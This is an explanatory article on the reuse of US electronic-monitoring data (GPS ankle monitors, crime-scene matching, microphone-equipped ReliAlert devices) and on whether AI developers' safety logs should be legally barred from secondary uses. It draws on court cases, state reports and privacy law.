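# Reuse of electronic monitoring data in the United States, and whether AI safety logs should be legally barred from other uses

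## Ankle monitors, AI safety logs and the reuse of data: the basics

Electronic monitoring is the supervision of a person through a worn device or phone app that reports presence, location, alcohol use or other data to an authority. American criminal courts order it for people awaiting trial or serving sentences outside prison, and immigration authorities use it on people facing deportation. AI developers keep safety logs, a newer kind of record containing what users typed, what the system answered and the results of the developer's checks for misuse. Both kinds of data have been used for purposes other than those that justified collecting them.

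In July 2020 a Massachusetts judge released Anthony Govan, who faced gun and domestic-violence charges, on condition that he wear a GPS device and keep away from his ex-wife. After a shooting in another part of Boston two weeks later, a detective asked the probation service which people on its monitors had been nearby, and Govan was one of five. He pleaded guilty but appealed over the use of the data. In *Commonwealth vs. Anthony Govan* (Gaziano, 2025), the state's highest court ruled that the police had not carried out a search.

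The other case began in June 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, flagged and banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. According to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold for doing so. After Van Rootselaar carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, OpenAI gave the police information about the teenager's use of ChatGPT, according to a company statement in Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*.

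### Function creep

Secondary use is any use of data for a purpose other than the one for which they were collected. Function creep is a narrower term for the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes beyond those that justified it, usually without a new decision to allow them. For years people used the term loosely, as a complaint. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), Bert-Jaap Koops, a law scholar at Tilburg University, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defined it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

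In this definition, a system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do. The change is transformative because the system begins doing a different kind of thing, imperceptible because the people around it take the new use for more of the same, and contestable because nobody has yet debated it. Suppose a probation officer checks whether one man was at home at ten o'clock, and a detective checks who was on a certain street at half past one. They may query the same database with the same software, but the officer is enforcing a court order against a known person, while the detective is searching the records of everyone on the system for a suspect in a crime unrelated to any of their court orders.

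For Koops, a change is creep rather than ordinary innovation when people fail to acknowledge it as a transformation that calls for discussion. If a legislature debated and passed a law giving detectives access to bail-monitor data, opponents could see the new use and fight it, whether or not it was wise. Koops treats the pejorative label as a way to demand a debate that has not happened, and using it does not settle how that debate should come out.

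Arif Kornweitz, an AI ethics researcher, criticizes the concept of function creep in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Kornweitz argues that developers build data systems to be repurposed, so creep is how the systems normally work, and that calling it an exception flatters developers by suggesting a control over use that nobody has. The objection fits GPS monitors rather well. A device that must show that its wearer stayed away from one address also records every other address the wearer visits, so it collects data suited to other uses from the first day. Still, even a predictable change may be one that nobody voted on, which is what concerns Koops.

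### Types of monitor and the people on them

The oldest common type of electronic monitor uses radio. *Electronic Monitoring*, a guide by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describes a home unit that detects the wearer's device within a set range and sends confirmation to a monitoring centre, which is enough to enforce a curfew. GPS devices use satellites to find the wearer's position. Active ones transmit it at set intervals, and passive ones store it for later download. The supervising agency can draw exclusion zones on a map, such as the streets around a victim's home, and receive an alert when the wearer enters one. Alcohol monitors analyse sweat and report an estimated blood alcohol level every hour, while breath testers require samples at random times and usually have a camera.

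Phone apps are the newest type of electronic monitoring. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports people, uses one called SmartLINK. According to Documented (2025), a New York news site, the app uses facial recognition, voice identification and GPS to confirm where a person is at check-ins. Hankinson (2025) told a House of Representatives committee in *Hankinson Written Testimony* that roughly half of SmartLINK users used their own phones and the rest carried a contractor's device that ran only that app.

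These differences determine what data can be reused. A radio-frequency record can show that someone was away from home during a burglary, but not where they were, while a GPS record can place them at the scene. A state agency and a private vendor often share control of the database that holds these records, and EFF found that the rules on access, storage and retention were often unclear.

People wear ankle monitors in several legal situations. Some are on pretrial release, which means they have been charged with a crime and are free on conditions while they await trial. Others are on probation, a sentence served in the community, or on parole, which is supervised release from prison before a sentence ends. Others are in immigration proceedings, most of which are civil and involve no criminal charge.

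Nobody publishes an official national count of people on electronic monitoring. The best estimate comes from *People on Electronic Monitoring* (Zhang, Kang-Brown and Kotler, 2024), a study for the Vera Institute of Justice, which campaigns against mass incarceration. Its figures come from agencies in all 50 states and more than 500 counties, the federal courts and prisons, and ICE. For an earlier count, the Pew Charitable Trusts surveyed the 11 largest monitoring companies, a method that would now miss newer local vendors and phone apps.

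| Authority | 2015 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 47,080 | 52,670 | 68,283 |
| State | 52,404 | 60,501 | 65,130 |
| Federal courts and prisons | 9,661 | 9,680 | 17,308 |
| ICE | 26,625 | 101,568 | 103,933 |
| Total | 135,771 | 224,419 | 254,654 |

ICE's number then more than tripled, to about 360,000 in 2022, which probably brought the national total to nearly half a million. ICE's number has since fallen by about half. Kang-Brown (2026), in *The federal system*, a briefing for the Prison Policy Initiative, put ICE's "alternatives to detention" programme at 183,181 people on 11 July 2026. That is not an exact count of devices because, according to TRAC's *ICE Alternatives to Detention Programs*, the programme supervises people through technology or through more frequent check-ins. The latest figure for the criminal courts is Vera's, about 150,700 in mid-2021. Kang-Brown's total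 of 140,258 people under federal criminal supervision cannot update it, since supervision does not always involve a monitor.

People on monitors aren't representative of the public either. Zhang and colleagues found that Black people made up 74 percent of those on monitors in Chicago in 2021, but 23 percent of residents. Crime-scene matching means searching the stored locations of everyone on monitors for people who were near a crime when it happened. The disparity matters there because only people already on monitors can turn up in the results.

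### What a safety log contains

Safety logs are the prompts, outputs, metadata, agent actions, classifier scores and reviewer notes that an AI developer keeps to detect or study misuse or dangerous behaviour. A prompt is what the user types or uploads, and an output is the system's answer. Metadata are details about the exchange, such as the account, time, device and internet address. Agent actions are steps the system takes beyond writing, such as opening web pages or editing files for the user. A classifier is a program that estimates how likely an exchange is to belong to a forbidden category. If the score is high enough, a human reviewer may look at the exchange and leave a note.

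CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited "automated tools and human investigations" with finding Van Rootselaar, and these match the last two steps. Developers differ in what they store and for how long, but an invented record shows the general form.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Account 40718; 3 March 2026, 23:52; web browser; internet address in Ohio |
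| Prompt | A question about when a named pharmacy warehouse takes deliveries and when its guards change shift, with a remark that the user is writing late because a new sleeping pill is not working |
| Output | The warehouse's public opening hours, and a refusal to estimate the guards' shifts |
| Agent actions | Opened the warehouse's website; ran two searches; saved a file named "chapter 9" |
| Classifier score | Planning a theft: 0.71 (anything above 0.60 goes to a reviewer) |
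| Reviewer note | Earlier chats contain chapters of a crime novel. Probably research. No action. |

Some fields are more reliable than others. The prompt records what someone typed but not why. The score is a program's guess, and the note is one employee's opinion after perhaps a few minutes of reading. A detective investigating a burglary at that warehouse would want the prompt and might never see the note. The record also includes details unrelated to theft, such as the sleeping pill, which might interest an insurer.

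### The legal terms

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids the government to search people unreasonably. The government conducts a search whenever it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy, meaning one that the person actually has and that society is prepared to accept. In *Grady v. North Carolina* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a state conducts a search when it attaches a device to someone's body without consent to track them. State constitutions can protect more than the Fourth Amendment does, but not less, and Gaziano decided Govan's case under the Massachusetts constitution.

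Courts presume that a search without a warrant is unreasonable, so the government must justify it. It can do so by showing that its legitimate interests outweighed the intrusion. Massachusetts judges consider how much privacy a person in that position could expect, how much the search intruded on that privacy, and how far the search served an interest that the law recognises. A person on pretrial release can expect less privacy than an ordinary citizen but more than someone on probation. The Massachusetts bail statute determines which interests count. They include getting the defendant to court, protecting victims and witnesses and, in domestic-violence cases, protecting the community.

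Consent is another justification, but the government has to prove that the person gave it without open or implied coercion, which may be hard when the alternative to a monitor is jail. Consent can also cover only some uses. Criminal Legal News reported that the trial judge in *Commonwealth v. Norman*, a Massachusetts robbery case, found that the defendant had agreed to GPS monitoring only for enforcing the conditions of his release, not for general policing.

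The usual remedy for an unlawful search is suppression, which means the judge excludes the evidence from the trial, and often any other evidence it led the police to. According to Justia's *Commonwealth v. Norman*, the state's highest court upheld suppression of the location data that placed Norman at the robbery, because requiring him to wear the monitor had been unconstitutional. Suppression does not erase the data, and it does little for someone the police investigate but never charge.

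A separate question is whether the government conducts a new search when it looks again at data it already holds. In Govan's case, EFF and several other groups argued that monitoring someone for one purpose does not justify warrantless access to the data for a completely different one. The court did not accept this argument.

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose constitutional privacy in information they voluntarily give to others. Read strictly, this doctrine would cover everything a user types into a chatbot, since the user has given it to a company. But the Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), requiring the government to get a warrant for seven days or more of a customer's past location records even though the phone company held them.

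Purpose limitation comes from data protection law and is best known from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) divides it into two duties. Whoever collects personal data must specify an explicit and legitimate purpose at the start, and nobody may then process the data in a way incompatible with that purpose without a further legal basis, such as the person's consent. "Incompatible" is open to interpretation, and Kornweitz notes that broad police and intelligence mandates can override the rule. The Fourth Amendment contains no such duty, and American courts mostly ask how the government obtained data, not whether it still uses the data for the original purpose.

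### Four kinds of limit

Legal limits on data can apply at different stages. A limit on collection prevents the data from being created. For example, a judge who only wants to enforce a curfew can order a radio-frequency device, which leaves no record of which street the wearer was on. But the court won't have that data either if it later needs it for its own purposes.

Retention limits allow an agency or company to collect data but require it to delete the data after a set time. The strictest version for AI systems is zero data retention, which means the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. The effect of a deletion rule depends on whether the data is deleted before someone requests it. The detective in Govan's case wrote to the probation service six days after the shooting, so a thirty-day rule would have made no difference. OpenAI flagged Van Rootselaar's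 account about eight months before the attack, so a rule that deleted flagged chats after six months would have left the company with far less to hand over.

Access limits govern who may see stored data and by what procedure. The standard American limit is a warrant, which police get by persuading a judge that there is probable cause. This protects people only as long as the law permits access for few reasons. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a design for tracing AI agents in China, acknowledges that if the law adds more reasons, tracing will expand too, and that no technical protocol can prevent this. A warrant requirement also binds only the police, so it doesn't prevent a police referral, in which a developer decides on its own to report a user.

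A use restriction forbids specific uses of data, such as presenting them as evidence in a trial, even by someone who holds the data lawfully. A probation office could keep its location records, and a developer its logs, but neither could use them in the forbidden ways. Such restrictions are difficult to enforce. *Digital identity architectures* (2023) points out that once an organisation has collected data, it is hard to constrain what the organisation does with them. An investigator who has read a restricted record also cannot forget it, and may find other evidence by following it up.

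Monitors and safety logs differ in ways that affect all of these limits. The state imposes a monitor on a particular person, who may go to jail for refusing it, whereas people choose to use a chatbot, often without knowing that a reviewer might read what they write. A monitor mostly records places and times, while a safety log mostly contains text, some of it about people who have never used the product. The Constitution binds a probation office directly because it is part of the government, but the Fourth Amendment does not restrain a private company acting on its own initiative.

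## From curfew checks to crime-scene matching, 1964 to 2011

Electronic monitoring began as a psychology experiment. In the early 1960s Ralph Schwitzgebel, a graduate student at Harvard, wanted to send signals to young offenders as they moved around the city, and his twin brother Robert joined the work. Ralph and two colleagues published their research programme in 1964. The brothers later took the surname Gable. Robert Gable recalls in *Looking back* (2011) that volunteers carried a radio transceiver that triggered repeater stations as they walked, lighting up their location on a map in the laboratory. The researchers paid them for interviews and gave bonuses of cash, food or sports tickets to those who went to work, attended classes or stayed sober.

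Ralph Schwitzgebel's *Issues in the Use of an Electronic Rehabilitation System with Chronic Recidivists* reported a trial with sixteen volunteers, ranging from someone with more than a hundred arrests to a young businessman with no record. They could quit at any time, and most soon did. Seven continued for five days, four for ten days and two for more than 35, one of whom kept going for 167. Schwitzgebel hoped such a system would make it safe to release repeat offenders who would otherwise stay in prison. A parole officer could send a parolee a tone that meant "You're doing well" for getting to work on time, or a reminder at two in the morning to go home, and a therapist could send signals of interest and support.

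Schwitzgebel also proposed limits on the data. The system should carry tones, not speech, to protect the wearer and anyone nearby. Where possible, it should record only what related to the earlier offence, so for someone convicted of taking cars it might measure speed and ignore location. He wanted the system used only for repeat offenders on parole, and only after research had proved a lasting therapeutic benefit. But he also saw an advantage in keeping location records, since they could clear a wrongly accused parolee. The same records could also place a parolee at the scene of a crime, and police departments later built systems to do that.

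He warned of a "clear danger" that authorities would keep the surveillance and drop the therapist. He also feared that administrators would extend monitoring to people who did not normally go to prison, such as high-risk probationers, gang suspects, Communist Party members and government employees. Restricting monitoring to prisoners who volunteered might not help, because the authorities could lock people up for minor violations to release them on monitors. Criminologists use the term "net-widening" when a measure meant to replace prison brings more people under supervision.

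### The home tether

Almost no one backed the rehabilitation scheme. Monitoring returned in 1983 with a different aim, to relieve prison overcrowding. Jack Love, a judge in Albuquerque, New Mexico, put three offenders on a home curfew and had each wear an ankle transmitter the size of a cigarette packet. The device could not send encouragement. Acquaintances of the first wearer, a heroin user, kept away because they feared it was transmitting their conversations. The anklet could not transmit conversations, though some later devices could.

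Love's anklet sent a radio signal every 60 seconds to a receiver in the wearer's home, which passed it down the telephone line to a computer. Later tethers worked in much the same way. *Global Positioning System (GPS) Technology Use in Monitoring the Activities of Probationers* (2004), a report by Florida Senate staff, explains what happened when the signal stopped. The transmitter typically had a range of about 150 feet. If the wearer went further, the receiver alerted a monitoring station, which checked whether the person had permission to be out, such as for work or a religious service. Because signals also dropped out for innocent reasons, the station might telephone the house before it told the probation officer. A tamper-resistant strap stopped the wearer from leaving the transmitter at home.

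The receiver detected only whether a signal arrived. A day's record might therefore show the wearer in range until 07:31, out of range until 17:52 and in range for the rest of the evening. An officer could see that the wearer had left in time for work but not whether they had gone there.

By 1986 officials were describing electronic monitoring as a punishment. In the Los Angeles Times' *Watchful Sensor Gives Convicted Offenders 150 Feet of Freedom*, the man who introduced it in Clackamas County, Oregon, called house arrest "definitely punitive" and said the aim was to keep people working, paying taxes and supporting their families. Most people convicted of misdemeanours there were eligible, probably including some who would not have gone to jail anyway, which is how net-widening happens. Houk's *Electronic Monitoring of Probationers* (1984) had accepted that New Mexico's programme was less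 intrusive than some other electronic surveillance, but warned that it could lead to greater intrusions on the general public's privacy.

### GPS and the stored trail

Vendors sold GPS as a way to track people away from home, which house-arrest systems could not do. Bob Martinez, a former Florida governor and federal drug czar who headed Pro Tech Monitoring, complained in Government Technology that with house-arrest systems, "if you're not home, no one knows where you are."

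A GPS receiver calculates its position from differences in how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. Florida permitted active GPS monitoring of offenders in 1997, and two companies brought devices to market the next year. The technology improved sharply in May 2000, when the government stopped degrading the civilian signal. *GPS Monitoring Practices in Community Supervision* (Heaton, 2016), a report for the Justice Department's research institute, states that the devices record a position as often as once a minute. At that rate, one person generates 1,440 time-stamped points a day, compared with the two or three changes a tether might log.

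Supervisors wanted the location points mainly to enforce exclusion zones. Florida, for instance, could use them to detect a sex offender who came within 1,000 feet of a school. Software can do this by comparing each point with a map and could then discard those outside the zones, but Florida's corrections department or its contractor archived every point. Florida Senate staff observed that police could therefore ask for a search of the database to find out whether anyone on a monitor had been near a crime.

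The number of people leaving such trails grew quickly, mainly because of the tracking of sex offenders. Heaton cites an estimate of at least 44,000 tracking devices in use by 2009. By one count, 33 states had passed laws requiring GPS tracking of sex offenders by 2010, although many had not yet started it. A review of state codes in the late 2000s found only 19 that made electronic monitoring mandatory. Shekhter's *Every Step You Take, They'll Be Watching You* examines lifetime monitoring under California's Proposition 83 and opens with the case of Phillip Garrido. The state fitted him with a GPS device in 2008 while he was holding a kidnapped woman and her two daughters in his backyard, so his trail would have shown him at home.

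Sheriffs also put GPS devices on people awaiting trial. The sheriff of Citrus County, Florida, tracked 120 of them in a little under 18 months, for an average of 29 days each. Rehabilitation and punishment, the original reasons for monitoring, did not apply to these people because no court had convicted them. The remaining reasons were to get them to court, protect the public and save jail space.

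Police wanted the location data for investigations. In 2004 a man who had violated his probation was charged with murdering an eleven-year-old girl, Carlie Brucia, and Florida law enforcement officials lobbied for $35 million to track people continuously after release. In Security Sales & Integration's *Florida Considers GPS Tracking of Parolees*, a county sheriff conceded that tracking probably would not have saved her life, but argued that the police would have found her body within minutes instead of days.

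### How crime-scene matching works

Several Florida law enforcement agencies had started on an automatic version of such a search in 1998, as Frost (2002), in *Florida's Innovative Use of GPS for Community Corrections*, recounts. They called it CrimeTrax. Crime-scene matching of this kind is a simple algorithm:

1. Take a crime report and note its location and time.
2. Choose a radius around the location and a time window around the crime.
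3. From the stored points of everyone on a monitor, select those that fall inside the window.
4. Measure the distance from each of these points to the crime scene, and keep the ones within the radius.
5. List the people whose devices produced the remaining points.

Frost's *Satellite Tracking of Probationers and Parolees* set out a plan for matching offenders' locations with crime reports across a whole state. A device the size of a wristwatch, which nobody had yet built, would record the wearer's location every 60 seconds and download the day's trail when the wearer got home. Local police would upload their crime reports daily. A server at the state's law enforcement department would compare the two and notify police and probation officers of any "hit". The comparison would cover everyone on a monitor every day, whether or not a detective suspected them. Frost expected this to deter crime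 by removing offenders' anonymity, and to save detectives time by ruling out people whose trails put them elsewhere.

The first working product was VeriTracks, from Veridian and later General Dynamics. American City & County's *Connecting The Dots* reports that Seminole County, Florida, hired Veridian in 2002 to compare the movements of people on pretrial release with crime reports. According to Nextgov's *System uses GPS to keep tabs on parolees* (2002), the system e-mailed officials a summary every morning that listed the crimes, the parolees who had been near them and how long they had stayed. By 2005, Pro Tech was selling a rival product, also called CrimeTrax. Heaton notes that only two vendors offered broad automatic matching in 2009, but that most let an agency check a single address against the recorded locations of everyone it monitored.

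The best published figures come from Florida. Between August 2002 and October 2004, the state's system tracked about 4,800 people and took in 1,102,800 crime reports. It produced 231,351 hits, or about 48 per person. In roughly the same period, General Dynamics and a trade journal counted 11 crimes that matching had helped to solve, about one for every 21,000 hits. The true number may be higher, since no agency was collecting results, but Florida Senate staff found no firm evidence that any of the 11 cases had led to a conviction.

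Some of those successes did help detectives. In June 2004 police in Sanford had no suspect in a theft until the system showed that a man on pretrial release had been nearby. His location data also showed visits to a pawn shop whose records linked him to the stolen property, and a fingerprint from the scene matched his. Police identified him through the location data, but the case against him rested on evidence they found afterwards.

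Most hits don't help investigators, because a person can be near a crime for many reasons and the recorded position is only approximate. Heaton says most handheld GPS units are accurate to about 15 metres, and less accurate where signals bounce off tall buildings. In a hypothetical burglary, somebody breaks into a house between 14:00 and 15:00 while five people on monitors are in the area. Two of their recorded positions are badly off because of a nearby apartment block.

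| Person | True closest distance | Recorded closest distance | On the list at 50 m? | On the list at 200 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The burglar | 0 m | 60 m | No | Yes |
| A neighbour, at home | 90 m | 45 m | Yes | Yes |
| A passenger on a bus | 120 m | 130 m | No | Yes |
| A shop worker | 180 m | 170 m | No | Yes |
| A patient at a clinic | 215 m | 195 m | No | Yes |

With a radius of 50 metres, the software lists the neighbour but not the burglar. With a radius of 200 metres, it lists the burglar and four innocent people, one of whom never came within 200 metres of the house. The larger circle covers sixteen times the area, so the list would be longer on a busier street. A longer time window would also lengthen the list. If the owners had been away for the weekend and could not say when the break-in happened, the software would list everyone on a monitor who passed the house during those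 two days.

This example also assumes that the burglar was wearing a monitor, and most burglars are not. Suppose the police run 1,000 searches, each returns four innocent matches, and 20 also return the culprit. The lists then contain 4,000 innocent matches and 20 correct ones, so each match has about a one in 200 chance of being the culprit. A detective who doesn't know this may start by suspecting the neighbour instead of treating the match as only a reason to check further.

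The errors can also hide someone who was at the scene. GPS needs a clear view of the sky, and Veridian's own programme manager told Nextgov that a device could lose its signal inside a building or between tall ones. A person who spent the hour of the burglary indoors may have no usable points for that time, so the lack of a match doesn't prove they were somewhere else.

### Whether monitoring met its aims

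Florida's corrections department approved electronic monitoring in 1987 to track convicted people, enforce the terms of their release and reduce reoffending, according to CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department database of programmes. The department's 2003 controlled study found that people on monitors were 55.7 percent less likely to commit a new offence in the two years after placement than people supervised without them. But the researchers had too little GPS data to measure the effects of GPS devices and radio tethers separately, so the result is not evidence that storing a location trail worked better than checking a curfew.

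Other figures from the department, for people placed on monitors in 2001 and 2002, do separate radio tethers from GPS. Within two years, officials had revoked the supervision of 12.3 percent of people on tethers and 26.3 percent of those on GPS, compared with 41.6 percent of everyone on community control, a strict form of supervision. Absconding was lowest among people on GPS, at 0.3 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for those on tethers. But the groups were different to begin with. Nearly a third of the people Florida placed on GPS the following year had committed sex offences, compared with about one in eight of those on tethers, and officers may well have watched the people on GPS more closely.

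The Senate staff reviewed this evidence and found it difficult to name any significant overall advantage of passive GPS over a radio tether for supervision. CrimeTrax planned to use passive GPS. If the staff were right, the additional data did little for probation officers, and the strongest reason for collecting it was the police search.

Heaton describes a study of 784 high-risk gang members released from prison in California between 2006 and 2009. Half were on GPS, and the other half were a comparison group with similar backgrounds. Those on GPS were less likely to be arrested again, including for violent crimes, but more likely to violate parole. This seems to be because officers who caught someone through the monitor often sent them back to prison through the parole board, without an arrest. So fewer arrests did not necessarily mean that people were behaving better.

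Evidence on pretrial release is weaker still. Skog and Lacoe (2022), in *Pretrial Electronic Monitoring in San Francisco*, analysed 4,738 periods of monitoring of 2,979 people between 2018 and 2021. Of the periods that had ended, the court had cut short 62 percent because of a new arrest, a missed hearing or a broken rule. Half of these terminations came within 15 days. Nearly 80 percent of people without stable housing failed to complete the programme, compared with about half of those with stable housing. Skog and Lacoe state that their study is not causal. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the same people would have done better or worse on ordinary release.

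The San Francisco figures do offer evidence on net-widening. Periods of pretrial monitoring in the city rose from 60 in 2016 to 1,659 in 2021, after a court told judges to consider whether defendants could afford bail and the county took steps to limit its jail population during the pandemic. A standard risk assessment put 66 percent of people on monitors in its highest category, compared with 70 percent of people who stayed in jail and 34 percent of people released under supervision without a monitor. This suggests that monitoring replaced jail for many people, as the reformers intended. But about 8 percent of those on monitors were in the lowest category, and for them monitoring looks more like an added condition of release than a substitute for jail.

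Results elsewhere differ. Skog and Lacoe cite a study from Santa Clara County, California, that compared people on monitors with a matched group and found better court attendance but no difference in arrests. Another, of federal defendants in New Jersey, found that those on monitors were slightly more likely to be arrested or miss court. A 2020 review of research on monitoring before and after conviction found that it reduced reoffending overall, but mostly among sex offenders, in Europe, and where it replaced prison after a conviction. In a 2011 survey of people on monitors, 22 percent of respondents said they had been fired or asked to quit because of the device, although one hope for monitoring was that it would keep people in work.

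None of these studies measured crime-scene matching. In 2004, Florida Senate staff recommended that the state keep better records of the arrests and convictions that the matching produced.

### The legal authority for each use

The Schwitzgebels relied on their subjects' consent. Love got reluctant permission from New Mexico's highest court, and a year later Houk was still asking in an article whether monitoring was a valid condition of probation under state and federal statutes.

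By 2004 Florida had statutes authorizing most forms of electronic monitoring. Judges could order it as a condition of probation or community control, or of release before trial. The corrections department could also impose it on some people without a court order, but did not, because courts had ruled that a person's supervision could not be revoked for refusing. The authority to monitor sex offenders came from the state laws passed in the 2000s and, in California, from Proposition 83, which voters approved.

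Crime-scene matching in Florida began with a federal technology grant, which the corrections department won for a pilot in November 2003. Within a year, 73 law enforcement agencies had accounts on the system. When the department next bought GPS equipment, it required data compatible with the matching software. The statutes that the Senate staff listed concerned who could be put on a monitor, and none dealt with police searches of the data.

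The staff openly described the new use in detail and recommended moving its oversight from the corrections department to the state's law enforcement department or attorney general, because it mainly benefited the police. This fits Koops's worry about missing debate much better than his idea of an imperceptible change, since the only legal issue the staff examined was whether jailing people who had not paid their monitoring fees would amount to imprisonment for debt.

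Colorado was more cautious. When other agencies asked its corrections department for blanket access to location data, the attorney general's office reviewed recent legislation and advised against granting access. According to Heaton, police had to send the department the details of a crime, and the department sent back any matches. Detectives could not browse the location data themselves, but each search still included the movements of people nobody suspected.

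## Speech recording and immigration enforcement, 2012 to 2026

In Albuquerque in 1983, people avoided the first wearer of Judge Love's anklet because they feared it was transmitting what they said. Thirty years later, SecureAlert (later renamed Track Group) was supplying courts with a GPS ankle monitor that could transmit speech, using a built-in mobile phone with a microphone and a speaker. In 2014 the company released a model called the ReliAlert XC3.

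The Appeal's *Chicago is Tracking Kids With GPS Monitors* describes how an officer, or an employee at the company's monitoring centre, can call a wearer through the device. The device is supposed to vibrate and play three notes before the line connects automatically, then play three more when the call ends. The wearer can press a button to reach the monitoring centre but cannot decline a call from it. AJ Gigler, a Track Group vice president, presented this as an advantage, since people can ignore their own phones but with the monitor "they have no choice". An officer can warn someone about a low battery or a forbidden street before the lapse leads to an arrest.

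The wearer cannot refuse a call, so the tones and vibration are the only sign that somebody may be listening. A court in Puerto Rico heard evidence on whether staff could open the line without the tones or vibration.

### The Puerto Rico hearing

Covas Quevedo (2013) described this hearing in *Caution* in October 2013, although later reports date it to 2014. In April 2013, Fermín Arraiza-Navas, a defence lawyer in San Juan, asked a prospective client about the GPS bracelet he wore as a condition of bail. The man answered, "They speak to me through that thing." An earlier client's bracelet had vibrated during a meeting. Arraiza-Navas cancelled the new meeting and asked the court to have the man's bracelet removed.

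At the hearing, a corrections agent put a bracelet on the podium and used it to call a SecureAlert technician in Utah, who testified through the device. The technician said the bracelet was supposed to vibrate when staff activated it from Utah, but that they could also activate it without warning. Arraiza-Navas pointed out that nobody in the courtroom had heard a signal when the call ended. The prosecutor replied that a vibration and a sound always came before the line opened, and that the challenge was premature because Arraiza-Navas had not shown that anyone had violated his client's rights.

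Accounts of the outcome differ. Covas Quevedo reported that Judge Elizabeth Linares ordered that the device be taken off while the defendant met his lawyer. In ABA Journal's *GPS ankle monitors can call and record people without consent*, Gigler said the court had denied the motion and found the challenge "totally meritless". Both may be right, since a judge can refuse to remove a monitor permanently but still allow it to be taken off temporarily.

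Gigler also called it "patently false" that anyone could activate the microphone without warning, which contradicts what the company's technician told the court. The company may have changed the design, since the technician was describing a device in use in 2013 and Gigler was defending the XC3, which came out a year later. But Gigler did not say it had changed, and no independent engineer has published a test of either model.

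### Cook County's contract

In January 2019 Cook County, which includes Chicago, agreed to lease 275 ReliAlert monitors for children awaiting trial, at $3.68 a day each. The contract also provided 350 monitors for adults on probation and 90 for the sheriff. CBS News' *Is Recording Conversations On Electronic Monitoring Ankle Bracelets Going Too Far?* put the contract's total value at more than $4 million. The children's previous monitors had no microphone, and staff had telephoned the children instead. The court's spokesman, Pat Milhizer, said the county chose the new monitors for their battery life and stronger band, and because some children were hard to reach by phone.

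Under the contract, Track Group recorded and time-stamped every call and kept the recordings on its servers for 18 months. Gigler told The Appeal that county officials had access to the files and could use them however they chose, including in criminal investigations. A reminder to charge a battery is of no use the next day, so the purpose of the calls did not explain why the recordings were kept that long. Milhizer later suggested that they could prove that staff had used the devices lawfully. That is a fair reason to let supervisors listen to a call when they investigate a complaint about it, but it would not justify letting detectives search the recordings.

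Probation officers began fitting the devices in February. After The Appeal asked about privacy that spring, Milhizer said the chief judge's office would tell Track Group to turn off recording while the office reviewed the matter. On 9 April the juvenile probation department also stopped using the calling feature. The county acted because a reporter had asked about the recordings, and no judge had ruled on them.

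The public could not easily check the rules either. Ader asked the department for its privacy and data-sharing policies the day after the calls stopped (*FOIA*, 2019). After dozens of reminders, the chief judge's office replied that the state's freedom of information law did not apply to it.

In May 2019 the federal agency that supervises defendants awaiting trial in Washington, D.C., signed a contract worth up to $4.1 million for the same model. The agency told Washington City Paper that it had disabled the calling feature. But a defence lawyer said a voice came through her client's monitor eight days after he was fitted with it, while he was at work with the agency's permission. She said the voice accused him of breaking his curfew and told him officers were coming for him, and that his supervisor heard it and fired him. The agency's chief of staff said that as far as he knew this had not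 happened.

In both places the microphone stayed on the wearer's leg, and the agency relied on a setting it could reverse. ReliAlert devices are also still in use or available elsewhere. Marion County, Indiana, had about 4,000 people on them in 2019, and SLED's *Approved Electronic Monitoring Devices* (2026), a list from South Carolina's state police, includes a newer model, the XC4. The list gives only names, so it doesn't show whether anyone there uses the voice feature.

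### Wiretap law and the right to silence

The federal Wiretap Act forbids anyone to intercept a private spoken conversation with a device unless a court authorises it or one participant consents. Some states are stricter. Illinois and California require everyone in the conversation to consent, according to New America's *A Wearable Wiretap* (2019). How these laws apply to an electronic monitor depends on who is talking.

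| Situation | Who may have consented | Federal law, without a court order | A law requiring everyone's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer calls about a low battery and records the answer | The officer, and the wearer if the consent form is valid | Allowed | Allowed if the form is valid |
| Staff silently open the line while the wearer talks to a friend | The wearer at most | Allowed only if the form covers silent listening | Forbidden |
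| Staff silently open the line while two relatives talk nearby | Nobody | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Gigler said that wearers expressly consented to a device capable of "communications occurring on a recorded line". That wording describes an announced call much better than silent listening. Kate Weisburd, a law professor at George Washington University who studies monitoring, objected that agencies treat agreement to wear a monitor as agreement to everything it can do. Even a wearer who signed the form freely could not consent for their mother or friends. The Illinois statute, however, is aimed at secret recording, so the three notes may put an ordinary call outside it, at least for people who know what the notes mean.

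The Wiretap Act also bars prosecutors from presenting at trial an unlawfully intercepted conversation or other evidence they found through it. This ban applies only to illegal interceptions, so if Cook County recorded a call lawfully, the act did not stop a detective from playing it a year later in an unrelated case.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to compel people to testify against themselves, but it gives wearers limited protection because they can stay silent even though they cannot refuse or end a call. In *Minnesota v. Murphy* (1984), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use a probationer's confession to his probation officer, because he had answered without claiming the right to silence and the state had not threatened to revoke his probation if he claimed it. A wearer would have a stronger argument if an officer asked about a crime through the monitor and threatened jail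 for not answering. If staff only overhear a remark, nobody has compelled it, and the wearer has better objections under the Fourth Amendment and wiretap law. Attorney-client privilege and the right to counsel separately protect conversations with a lawyer, which were Arraiza-Navas's concern.

None of the reporting from Puerto Rico, Chicago or Washington identifies a case in which prosecutors used a ReliAlert recording as evidence. Weisburd described such a case as a possibility and predicted litigation if it arose. Juvenile courts often hold closed hearings, so a case could have gone unreported. The evidence shows that the company could record wearers and that Cook County officials were free to give the recordings to detectives, but not that the officials ever did.

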